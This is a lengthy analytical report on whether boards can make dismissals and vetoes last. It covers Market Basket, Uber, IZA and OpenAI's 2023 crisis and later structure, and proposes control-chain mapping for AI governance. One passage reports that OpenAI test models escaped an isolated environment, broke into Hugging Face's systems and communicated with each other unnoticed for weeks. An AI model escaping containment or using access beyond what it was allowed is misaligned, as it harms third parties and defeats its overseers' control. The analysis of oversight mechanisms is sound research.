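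| Market Basket, 2014 | A new board majority, backed by most of the shares, could dismiss the chief executive | Staff walked out, customers stayed away and suppliers refused orders | One side of the family sold its shares, and he returned |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Three independent directors, elected by the majority owners, could dismiss the same chief executive | His allies rallied staff and promoted a boycott | The dismissal held |
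| Uber, 2017 | The founder could fill three board seats, and the investors against him had only about 40% of the votes | Five investors demanded that he resign | He resigned but stayed on the board |
| IZA, 2023 | A foundation owned the institute and chose its head | 678 academics threatened to give up their affiliations | The new head withdrew before starting |

Market Basket is a family-owned supermarket chain in New England with ninety stores and over 30,000 employees. Its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, lost his job twice, and a Delaware judge described both occasions in detail (Laster, 2026, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*).

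The 2014 dismissal began much like OpenAI's. A relative who had usually supported Demoulas changed sides, which gave his cousins a majority of the shares and then of the board. The new majority fired him, complaining that he did not keep the directors informed. During the walkout and boycott that followed, all the stores eventually closed, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The cousins then agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion. Altman's supporters could not have ended their dispute with a buyout, because OpenAI's nonprofit had no shares to buy.

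By 2025 the sisters had fallen out with Demoulas over his refusal to share information and his plan for one of his children to succeed him. Together the sisters held about 60% of the shares, and since 2019 they had elected three independent directors, who made up a majority of the board. In August 2024 these directors gave Demoulas a written list of requests, including budgets and a say over large building projects. He did almost nothing in response. In the spring they heard from two sources that his managers were telling employees to be ready to choose sides. They also learned that he had paid staff $15 million in bonuses for their support in 2014 without asking the board.

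The directors prepared for a second revolt. They had already asked someone to consider becoming interim chief executive, and now hired lawyers and three public relations firms. On 28 May 2025 they suspended Demoulas on full pay, along with his main lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law, so the people most likely to organise a walkout were out of the company before one began. Other executives ran the business. The suspended lieutenants still visited more than 25 company properties to rally support, and a campaign that Demoulas paid for repeated a newspaper columnist's call for a boycott.

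After an investigation and a failed mediation, the board dismissed Demoulas in September. The chief financial officer, Don Mulligan, became interim head (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). On 20 April 2026 Laster ruled that the directors had acted in good faith and found that the company was performing well without Demoulas. According to Particle News, Demoulas did not appeal.

The court did not make the dismissal last. It ruled almost eleven months after the suspension, and other people had been running the stores throughout that time. As far as the judgment shows, the directors in 2014 also had the right to dismiss Demoulas, but that dismissal did not last.

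Both boards acted in secret, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference between Market Basket in 2025 and OpenAI either. Market Basket's directors formed a committee without the one colleague they expected to warn Demoulas. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, explains that directors need not give a chief executive enough notice to fight back, provided they don't deceive anyone. But Market Basket's directors did share their plan with the people they would need afterwards.

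The two Market Basket dismissals are the closest here to a controlled comparison, since the company, the chief executive and the board's legal right to dismiss him were the same. But the second time, the owners were different, the board was better prepared, and the organisers were suspended. The directors had also learned from 2014, so the second case was not independent of the first. The staff may have been less willing to revolt after eleven years, too. Early in 2025 a retired executive told two of the directors that he doubted there would be a walkout or boycott. If he was right, the dismissal might have lasted with much less preparation.

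Uber's founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned even though he had strong formal protection. In June 2017, after months of scandals, five investors wrote to him and demanded that he leave immediately. Isaac (2017), in *Uber founder Travis Kalanick resigns as CEO*, reported that they held about 40% of the votes and that Kalanick controlled a majority. A later news report, reproduced by Stanford Law School, gives Kalanick only 16%. The majority may include allies' votes, because SiliconANGLE's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick resigns following shareholder revolt* (2017) mentions a report that the investors needed the support of two other early leaders, Garrett Camp and Ryan Graves, to force him out.

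Kalanick resigned the same day, saying he did not want Uber to be "distracted with another fight". He stayed on the board by appointing himself to one of the three seats he had the right to fill, which left him two more to fill. One of the five investors, Benchmark, soon sued to cancel all three seats and remove him from the board. Courthouse News reported in *Venture Capitalist Wants Ex-Uber CEO Kalanick Off Uber Board* that Benchmark feared he would use loyal directors to return as chief executive. Benchmark evidently thought his formal powers still mattered, even though they had not kept him in his job.

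The dispute at IZA, the German economics institute, was over the appointment of Armin Falk as its new head. The Deutsche Post Foundation was IZA's only shareholder, according to IZA's *Neuordnung der Forschungsinstitute der Deutsche Post Stiftung* (2023), so it clearly had the right to choose him. Times Higher Education's *Economist quits German research institute after academics protest* (2023) reported that within ten days, 678 academics had signed a letter against the appointment and Falk had asked to withdraw. The signatories objected to how Falk's previous institute had first responded to allegations of misconduct against him. An inquiry had not confirmed the allegations, and the signatories took no position on them. The threat in their letter therefore had more to do with one candidate than with loyalty to the outgoing head, which makes IZA less similar to OpenAI than it first appears.

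The academics could threaten to leave while the institute wanted them, but this was little use once the foundation that owned it no longer wanted to run it. In February 2025 the foundation, which had lost its funding from the logistics company DHL, announced that it would close IZA at the end of the year. According to the announcement, reproduced in *IZA in Bonn is closing down by December 31, 2025! Some remarks* (Zimmermann, 2025), the network's advisory panel had no part in the decision. LISER, another research institute, agreed to take over the network and its core activities (*IZA Network Announcement with LISER*, 2025).

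All these cases fit a pattern in which the side that gave way would soon have lost something it could not replace, such as its staff, customers or reputation. But the pattern is partly circular, because we judge how much each side stood to lose mainly by whether it gave way. The cases also differ in more ways than there are cases, so other explanations would fit them about as well.

### Powers that leave no trace

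Open conflicts are a small and unusual sample of the disagreements between boards and chief executives. Most disagreements probably end before outsiders hear about them, because one side expects to lose and gives way.

Suppose 1,000 boards each have a serious disagreement with their chief executive. In 700 cases the chief executive gives way in private. In 200 the board drops the matter because it fears a revolt. The other 100 boards dismiss the chief executive. Ninety of these dismissals pass quietly, ten cause a public revolt, and six of those ten end with the chief executive's return. These numbers are invented, but they show how differently the same boards can appear to different observers:

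- A newspaper reader sees the ten revolts and concludes that boards lose 60% of the time.
- A researcher who counts every dismissal finds that 6% fail.
- Someone who could see everything would find that the board failed to get its way in 206 of the 1,000 disagreements, or about 21%.

The newspaper reader underestimates how strong boards are, while the researcher overestimates it because the data leave out the 200 boards that never dared to act.

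A board that never dismisses anyone may be weak, or it may be fully obeyed. Suppose that, compared with putting up with a chief executive who ignores it, a board gains 4 from a dismissal that lasts and loses 6 from one that fails. If h is the chance that the dismissal lasts, the board should dismiss the chief executive only when 4h − 6(1 − h) is above zero, which means when h is above 0.6. Now suppose the chief executive knows all this, agrees about h and would rather obey than risk the job. When h is 0.9, the chief executive obeys, so the board has no need to dismiss them. When h is 0.1, the chief executive ignores the board, and the board puts up with it because a dismissal would probably fail.

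In this example a dismissal happens only if somebody misjudges h, as when the board thinks it is 0.8 and the chief executive thinks it is 0.1. Real boards also dismiss people for poor results, which obedience can't fix, but the example fits both OpenAI and Market Basket fairly well. OpenAI's directors seem to have overestimated their chance of success, since Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly. Demoulas seems to have underestimated his board's chance. In January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him, and they took it as a dare.

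The Market Basket judgment also shows that a board's votes can reveal little about what its directors think. In April 2024 the directors unanimously gave Demoulas a bonus and a raise, and he concluded that his job was safe. One of those directors, Steven Collins, later wrote a private report card that gave him an A for running the business and a D for his treatment of the family and related matters. Laster thought that cutting Demoulas's pay would have been "highly provocative". An outsider who saw only the vote would have taken it as a sign of agreement.

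The 2014 walkout was still influencing the board a decade later. When the directors discussed replacing Demoulas in 2024, their notes listed disruption and bad publicity among the risks. His supporters may have protected him throughout that time without acting again, because people remembered the walkout.

The lack of an open fight at OpenAI before November 2023 is weak evidence about who was in charge, because Altman may have dropped plans he knew the directors would reject, or the directors may have kept quiet because they expected to lose. The trial testimony covered Altman's actions at length but included very little about anything he decided not to propose.

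### Which general claims survive

The OpenAI episode alone is enough to show that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive does not always make the dismissal last, and Market Basket in 2014 is a second example. It is nearly as certain that a chief executive with determined supporters can still lose, as Demoulas did at Market Basket in 2025, though it is unclear how many employees would still have walked out for him.

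There is also good evidence that a group's power depends on the decision at stake. Market Basket's directors could not get Demoulas to give them a budget, but they could remove him. IZA's academics could stop an appointment but not the closure of the institute. So the failed dismissal at OpenAI makes it only somewhat more likely that the board would also have lost a dispute about a model's release, and it does not show that the board was weak in general.

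It is plausible that preparation and loyal owners help a dismissal last, but the evidence comes mainly from one supermarket chain, Market Basket. OpenAI's nonprofit had no owners who could have supported its directors as the sisters supported Market Basket's, so the idea might not apply to OpenAI even if it is correct.

This episode does not show that staff or investors usually defeat boards. Suppose someone starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for dismissals like Altman's. After seeing one failure, they should estimate the rate at about 67%, but it could easily be anywhere from 16% to 99%. Even this assumes that they picked the case at random, whereas most people have heard of OpenAI's board because its decision failed. A useful estimate would need a list of dismissals that includes the many nobody wrote about.

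## Has OpenAI's later structure changed who would prevail?

In late 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit still had legal control of the business. In 2023 it had managed the business through a subsidiary. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has instead chosen the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, who oversee the company's managers. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

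Microsoft's position changed first. It took a nonvoting observer's seat on the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Microsoft lost very little power over a future dismissal by leaving, because the seat carried no vote. The seat might have given Microsoft warning if directors discussed a dismissal at a meeting, but the four who dismissed Altman apparently acted without a meeting.

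### The Class N share

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control. Its December 2024 proposal would have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different plan, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 after both agreed not to object.

The Foundation received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company, but its control comes from a special class of stock called Class N. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation, as the Class N holder, the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself, or to create most kinds of new shares that could vote for directors.

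*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) pointed out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board. There may be just one Class N share. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post by a firm that registers companies, reports that the company's certificate authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, and the single share above the round number is probably the Class N share.

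Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot appoint directors, but they have some power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a director, though those other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes followed the stakes of October 2025, these shareholders had 74% of the votes and would have needed about nine tenths of those to remove a director without the Foundation. Microsoft held about 27%, which left the rest with 47%, too few to remove a director on their own.

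The Foundation would also choose any replacement directors, so investors could remove individual directors but not install their own. A director who wanted to keep their seat might still listen more to investors.

The restructuring narrowed the nonprofit's control over who runs the business. In 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman directly. The California agreement doesn't mention the chief executive's job, but in most Delaware companies the company's own board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. If that is true here and the company's board opposed a change, the Foundation would have to replace some of the company's directors before it could get a new chief executive.

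### What the states can enforce

The attorneys general could already supervise OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023, but they had no detailed agreement to enforce. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Under the California agreement, the Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a new mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. The company's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

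These terms are the best reply to critics of the restructuring. Even Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, thought the states might supervise OpenAI more closely in practice, although the nonprofit now controls less of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, considers the protections stronger than those in OpenAI's earlier proposals (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). So the nonprofit's legal control is stronger than it would have been under the 2024 plan. Compared with 2023, it is easier for a state to enforce but covers fewer decisions.

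The notice rule would have affected only part of the November 2023 crisis. A merger with Anthropic, which the directors discussed that weekend, would now require 21 days' notice, about four times the length of the crisis. But the California agreement does not require notice when a board dismisses a chief executive or a competitor offers to hire the staff. Even where notice is required, the attorney general might have to go to court to stop the change.

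The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public purpose against those interests. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it separates safety and security issues from other matters.

This could matter a lot in a dispute about the chief executive. The directors in 2023 complained about Altman's candour, and WilmerHale concluded that worries about product safety had not motivated them. If directors gave the same reason for a removal today, shareholders could argue that it was an ordinary management decision and that the board should have considered their losses. The directors would have a stronger case if they could show that the chief executive had misled them about a safety review.

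### Who can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's authority dates from a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has not published. Since the restructuring, the Foundation has had to tell California's attorney general before making any material change to it.

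The committee does not normally decide whether to release a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks from its models, employees on a Safety Advisory Group assess the risks and recommend safeguards. Stokel-Walker explained that the chief executive, or someone designated to act for him, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

It is unclear whether the company can release a model if the committee does nothing. Under the California agreement, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, as well as the power to order a halt. The company could go ahead if the committee can only order a halt, but not if each release needs the committee's approval. The contract that should settle this is not public. The question matters because the committee's members are part-time directors,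 who may be slow to notice a problem.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found it unclear who could make the final decision on important steps such as pausing development, or who could veto them.

The best evidence that the committee has effective authority comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He also said there had been no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the trial transcript.

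The committee has twice used its power to delay a release, and the company seems to have complied. But the public does not know which models were delayed or for how long. Altman may have agreed with the committee both times, or thought a short delay not worth fighting. There is no publicly known case in which the committee halted a release that the chief executive was determined to make.

The committee also depends on what the company tells it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Some of its staff had noticed agents communicating with one another as early as May, but it is not known whether anyone told the committee.

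OpenAI had not released these models, so the power to halt a release would not have prevented the break-in. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and could presumably have demanded safer testing if it had known about the earlier signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to look for such problems, although the company must supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs.

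### Nine directors on both boards

In late 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The California agreement required a second such director by late October 2026, and Christiano joined on 9 September. The banking executives David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both boards in July.

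Critics doubt that the nine people who sit on both boards can supervise themselves. As directors of the Foundation they must serve its mission, but as directors of the company they must also consider its investors in most decisions. Aprill said that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

*OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the first year under the agreement by critics of OpenAI, adds that some directors have outside business interests tied to OpenAI. D'Angelo and Altman own stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. A director whose other business depends on OpenAI has more to lose from a crisis there, though these ties don't show that any of the three would put profit ahead of safety.

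Overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's board also has an advantage, because directors who sit on the company's board see its plans and accounts. In 2022, the outside directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. A completely separate Foundation board might be more independent but less well informed.

Counting the votes shows how much difference Kolter and Christiano could make. Suppose that both want to dismiss the chief executive, that each of the other nine directors votes the same way on both boards, and that a simple majority is enough.

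| Directors on both boards who favour dismissal | Votes on the company's board (5 of 9 needed) | Votes on the Foundation's board (6 of 11 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3: fails | 5: fails |
| 4 | 4: fails | 6: passes |
| 5 | 5: passes | 7: passes |

The Foundation's separate vote changes the result only if exactly four of the nine favour dismissal. The Foundation could then remove some of the company's directors and appoint others who would dismiss the chief executive. Before Christiano joined, the same four and Kolter would have had five of ten votes, which is not a majority. His appointment therefore made the Foundation's power to remove directors useful in practice, though only in a narrow range of cases.

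Even this may be too generous. Schizer finds that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough until October 2025, which could mean that the decision has since moved to the company's board or now takes a larger majority. If both boards needed two thirds, the thresholds would be six of nine and eight of eleven, and the two extra votes would never change the result.

### Pressure from staff, suppliers and investors

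OpenAI's employees have more money at stake than in 2023. Current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation, Windows Central reported. In June 2026 OpenAI was planning another sale at an $852 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI Files Confidential IPO at $852B Valuation* (Hawley, 2026).

This doesn't necessarily make a revolt more likely to succeed. An employee with a large unsold stake has a strong reason to oppose anything that could lower its value, but also loses more by resigning. Someone who has already sold shares worth several million dollars can afford to leave, whether in support of the chief executive or in protest against him.

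Hiring all of OpenAI's staff would also cost another company much more now. Microsoft's 2023 estimate of $25 billion was about 29% of OpenAI's valuation at the time, and the same fraction of $852 billion is nearly $250 billion. The comparison is crude, since Microsoft's figure included pay and the staff's share of the company has surely changed, but even a quarter of that amount would be more than $60 billion. The staff therefore have more at stake in the outcome, and one employer is probably less likely to be able to cover all their losses.

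Microsoft has less power over OpenAI than it had in 2023, though still a lot. In a document for investors that CNBC saw in March 2026, OpenAI warned that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". But OpenAI also bought computing from CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had just promised it $110 billion. If Microsoft threatened to reduce its support, the directors could turn to other companies, which their predecessors could not.

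In another respect, Microsoft's position has improved. Its rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI, so the nonprofit can no longer use that exclusion to cut Microsoft off from future models. Microsoft could presumably still give a departing team much of the technology it needed.

Pressure from other suppliers has grown. By December 2025 OpenAI expected to spend roughly $665 billion on computing by 2030. If the board dismissed the chief executive, companies building data centres for OpenAI would want to know within days whether it could still pay. They would not need to threaten the board, because the directors would know that OpenAI needed investors' confidence to meet its commitments.

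OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman then ruled out 2026, saying it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety". On 18 November he said only that OpenAI planned to go public at some point, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026).

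The prospect of a listing already gives staff and investors a reason to avoid a crisis, much as the planned share sale did in 2023. After a listing, the directors would also see within minutes how the share price reacted to a dismissal. Public shareholders would have no vote on new directors as long as the Class N rights survived, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights will survive.

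OpenAI's draft prospectus might show how much the company thinks it depends on Altman, but a confidential filing keeps such details from the public at first, as Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* explains. In the investor document from March, OpenAI said that the business relied on "Key Personnel" without naming Altman or anyone else. This is weak evidence that he has become easier to replace, because the line was probably standard. OpenAI described its warning about Microsoft as a standard legal disclosure too, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*.

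Altman does not seem to have the protection that founders often get from their shares. He has no disclosed equity in OpenAI, according to PitchBook (2026), whereas the founders of Anthropic kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when it went public in November 2026. If Altman's position is secure, it is because directors, staff and investors support him.

### November 2023 under the new rules

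If some of the Foundation's directors lost trust in Altman in late 2026, they would not need an insider like Sutskever to remove him, because Altman is the only employee on either board. If a simple majority is enough, five of the nine people on the company's board could dismiss him, or Kolter, Christiano and four others could act through the Foundation.

Directors who wanted to remove Altman would find it harder to surprise him. A Delaware company's board can normally act without a meeting only if every director consents, so Altman, as a director, would probably hear about the plan beforehand. It is unclear whether the Foundation's bylaws still let a majority first remove other directors in writing, as four directors apparently did in 2023. If they do, a majority of six might have to remove all five of their colleagues before they could act unanimously, which would look much more like a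 coup than removing two directors did in 2023.

After the vote, the directors would again need a successor whom the staff would accept. Neither the Class N share nor the agreement with California would help much, since no state can order researchers to keep working for OpenAI. An attorney general who publicly confirmed that the directors were doing their duty might reassure some employees and discourage lawsuits. But the attorney general might prefer to stay out of a dispute about one person's job.

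If the staff threatened to leave, the directors could still end the crisis by taking Altman back and resigning, as most of them did in 2023. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing most of the board. If it does, the directors would have to explain themselves to a state official before they gave way, which could strengthen their bargaining position.

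A dismissal would probably have a somewhat better chance of lasting than in 2023, mainly because OpenAI depends less on Microsoft and hiring all its staff would be very expensive. This is a guess about how thousands of people would behave, and the larger sums at stake could easily outweigh both advantages. The documents show only that the Foundation has the legal means to begin a dismissal.

The Foundation would be in a much stronger position if it only wanted to hold back a model. The committee could act without replacing anyone, and by Kolter's account it has already done so twice. Altman would also find it awkward to object in public, because in September 2026 he defended OpenAI's complicated structure by saying the company must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Holding back OpenAI's most important model for six months, just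 before a listing, would be a harder test of the committee's authority.

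## How can a control chain be drawn to show effective authority?

An ordinary chart of OpenAI in November 2023 showed who could dismiss Altman, but not whose cooperation the dismissal needed. Safety engineers' diagrams are a better starting point, because engineers draw them to find out how an instruction can fail. They still need additions to show whether a board could make a dismissal last.

### Four conditions for control

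Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions that a controller must meet. A thermostat meets all of them:

- It has a goal, which is the temperature someone has set.
- It can act on the room by switching the heating on and off.
- It contains a model of the room, though a very simple one: the current temperature, the target and a rule about what heating does.
- It gets feedback from a sensor.

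A controller that fails one condition can cause an accident even if it meets the others. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* could steer the ship, but left the mooring wrongly believing that the car deck doors were shut.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who study safety management in nuclear power, give almost the same list, with a "preference function" in place of a goal. This is a ranking of the possible outcomes, which is a more demanding requirement than a goal. OpenAI's directors shared a mission, but Sutskever and Toner seem to have ranked the outcomes differently.

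The 2023 board did better on some conditions than others, and its scores depend on which task it was trying to do.

| Condition | Overseeing Altman before 17 November | Making the dismissal last |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes: the nonprofit's mission | Partly: the directors agreed on removing Altman, but not on how much to risk for it |
| Ability to act | Untested | Partly: they could fill his job but could not keep the staff |
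| Model | Partly: they had come to doubt what Altman told them | No: they misjudged both the staff and Murati |
| Feedback | Partly: much of it came through Altman, and many of the complaints about him came from two managers | Yes, but only after they had acted |

These scores are judgments, and the directors might dispute some of them. The bottom right entry is perhaps the most surprising. By Monday night the directors knew almost exactly how many employees opposed them, better information than most boards ever get about their staff, but they had needed it when they signed the papers on Thursday. *Engineering a Safer World* warns that delays of this kind limit how well any controller can correct a problem.

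The book also lists four mistakes that a controller with a wrong model can make. It can give a harmful command, fail to give a necessary one, give a command at the wrong time, or stop too soon or carry on too long. People who disagree about November 2023 tend to disagree about which of these mistakes the directors made. In their letter, the staff treated the dismissal itself as the harmful command. Someone who thinks the directors were right about Altman might say they failed to give a necessary explanation, or acted before they were ready. Someone who would have accepted the loss of the company could say they gave up too soon. The list can't settle this disagreement, because what counts as a mistake depends on the goal.

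### What the arrows leave out

The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's work, draws commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows.

An arrow shows only that a channel exists. According to the handbook, "A control structure does not assume obedience", and analysts ask in later steps how people might ignore a command.

According to the *STPA Handbook*, drawing the diagram can make some flaws obvious. A controller may give commands without the feedback needed to choose them well, or receive feedback without being able to act on it. Two controllers may give conflicting commands. OpenAI had examples of all three. The outside directors could dismiss the chief executive but learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Many employees knew the models well but had no say in who ran the company. Murati was trying to bring Altman back while the directors were hiring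 Shear.

However, the usual arrows don't distinguish between information and pressure. The staff's letter and a monthly sales report would both be upward arrows, although only ignoring the letter would have put the company at immediate risk of collapse.

The handbook has a category for inputs that are neither commands nor feedback, and the staff's work and Microsoft's computing both belong in it. To show effective authority, we can draw each as a cooperation arrow from the people who supply it to the people who depend on it, and label the arrow with who could withdraw the cooperation and how quickly. A lawsuit by investors might have taken months to hurt OpenAI's directors, but the staff could have left within days.

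### A procedure for one decision at a time

A map of everything that happens in a company would be unreadable, and effective authority varies by decision anyway. It is more practical to map one decision in seven steps:

1. Name the decision. "Dismiss the chief executive" is specific enough, but "oversee safety" is not, because it covers dozens of decisions that need different people.
2. Find the legal right. Record who may decide, how many votes they need, and which law, bylaw or contract gives them the right.
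3. List everyone whose cooperation the decision needs after somebody has made it. For a dismissal, this usually includes a successor, the senior managers, the staff, and the firms that supply money and essential services.
4. Record each party's outside option. Include what they would lose by leaving and who might compensate them for it.
5. Record what the decision-makers can learn, and from whom. If all their information comes from the person they are supposed to supervise, write that down.
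6. Record whether anyone has used or tested the power, when, and what happened.
7. Grade the evidence for each entry. A binding document or a public event is strong evidence. Sworn testimony and a regulator's summary of confidential contracts are medium. Anonymous press reports are weak, and so is a guess about what somebody could do.

The third and fourth steps are based on economists' work on exit threats, and the fifth on Leveson's conditions on models and feedback.

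The third step matters because a decision that depends on many people can be likely to fail even if each of them is likely to cooperate. If a dismissal needs five independent things to go right, and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

In practice, the links in a control chain are often not independent. Suppose three of the five would fail together if a competitor offered to hire everyone, that there is a 10% chance of such an offer, and that the other two links each have a 90% chance of holding. The dismissal then has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of lasting. This is better than the 59% for five independent links, but most of the risk now comes from a few events, which a board should find out about in advance. These numbers are invented, and a real board could only guess at its own, but the exercise might stop directors from treating a four-to-nothing vote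 as final.

The *STPA Handbook* advises starting with large groups, such as two or three pilots treated as one "flight crew", and adding detail later. For a dismissal, an analyst soon has to divide the board into individual directors. OpenAI's four directors could dismiss Altman only while Sutskever agreed with the other three, which a single box marked "board" would not show.

### OpenAI's chart, redrawn

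Applying the procedure to Altman's dismissal gives the arrows below. "Outsider" means someone who read OpenAI's public filings and the business press carefully but knew nobody at the company.

| From and to | What the arrow stands for | Could an outsider have drawn it on 16 November 2023? | Evidence today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board to chief executive | Power to dismiss and replace him | Yes, from the bylaws | Strong |
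| Chief executive to board | Reports on products and safety | Yes, but without knowing that the directors doubted them | Medium, and disputed |
| Sutskever and Murati to the outside directors | Complaints and screenshots about Altman | No: needed the court record | Medium |
| Staff to board | Work, which they could stop within days | Yes | Strong |
| Microsoft to staff | Jobs at matching pay | Partly: its money, computers and licence were known, but not what it would spend | Strong |
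| Thrive Capital to staff | Cash for their units | Probably, from press reports | Strong |
| Microsoft to board | Computing, which it might have slowed | In outline | Weak: the terms are confidential and nobody has shown that it made a threat |
| Microsoft to board | Veto over mergers and dissolution | No: needed the court record | Medium |
| Microsoft to Altman | Opinions about new directors | No: needed the court record | Strong that it gave them, weak on their effect |
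| Attorneys general to board | Enforcement of the charitable purpose | Yes | Strong, though they did not step in |

An outsider could have drawn the two arrows that mattered most to the outcome, because it was publicly known that OpenAI's researchers could resign and work for a competitor and that Microsoft had the means to employ them. The court record mainly added arrows for information and opinions, such as Murati's screenshots and Microsoft's texts about directors. These arrows help explain why the directors acted as they did and how the parties negotiated the settlement, but the staff could have defeated the dismissal without them.

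The court record was more useful for judging how strong the arrows were. In 2023 an outsider could not have known how much Microsoft was prepared to spend on hiring the team, or how much resigning could cost employees under the Aestas agreement.

Hindsight also makes the table tidier than it would have been at the time. An outsider working on 16 November would have drawn an arrow from Google to the staff, since Google could also have hired them, and perhaps one from each large customer. Nobody could have said which of these would matter. The finished map would have shown that the dismissal needed the cooperation of several hundred people who could easily leave, that one supplier could hire them all, and that the board had never tested its power over Altman. From this, an outsider could have concluded that the dismissal was risky, but could not have predicted that it would fail within five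 days.

### Does an untested power count?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, argues that a power to stop something is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. The sixth step applies this rule to each power in the chain.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to state publicly who inside the company can stop a model's training or release, and who outside it checks the decision. Each answer should contain four things:

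- the person who owns the decision
- the date on which the arrangement came into force
- a number that somebody else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened

They also propose that each company publish a "governance map" showing who holds each power, who can override it, and which body must be told about an override. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in persuading companies to keep such records.

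The first requirement is to name a person rather than a committee, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by pointing to a group. This works for releasing a model, which at OpenAI is normally up to the chief executive. It works less well for dismissing a chief executive, because the law gives that power to a majority of directors rather than to any one of them. The nearest equivalent would be to record how each director voted and why.

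Few AI companies describe even a senior risk officer. In the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues examined, the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described the post in detail.

One objection to treating an untested power as unproven is that using a power can destroy it. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power once, when they dismissed Altman, and three of the four lost their seats. If they had never tried, Altman might have kept believing that they could dismiss him, and so been more careful with them. A rule that rewards boards for using their powers could encourage them to start fights they will lose.

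Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from the collapse of Credit Suisse, over a weekend in 2023, that regulators must use their powers and not just hold them. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, which was to take away the bank's licence. The example can also support the other side, because taking away a large bank's licence might itself have brought the bank down. A power that destructive is hard to test or use, so FINMA had an understandable reason to hesitate.

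A test can also be much less disruptive than real use of a power, but a less disruptive test gives weaker evidence. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a board could halt a model's release. The board orders a two-day delay to a minor product as a drill. If the board has the power to halt a release, the company complies with 95% probability. If it doesn't, the company still complies with 70% probability, since a two-day delay disrupts very little. If the company complies, the chance that the board has the power rises only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.35), or about 58%.

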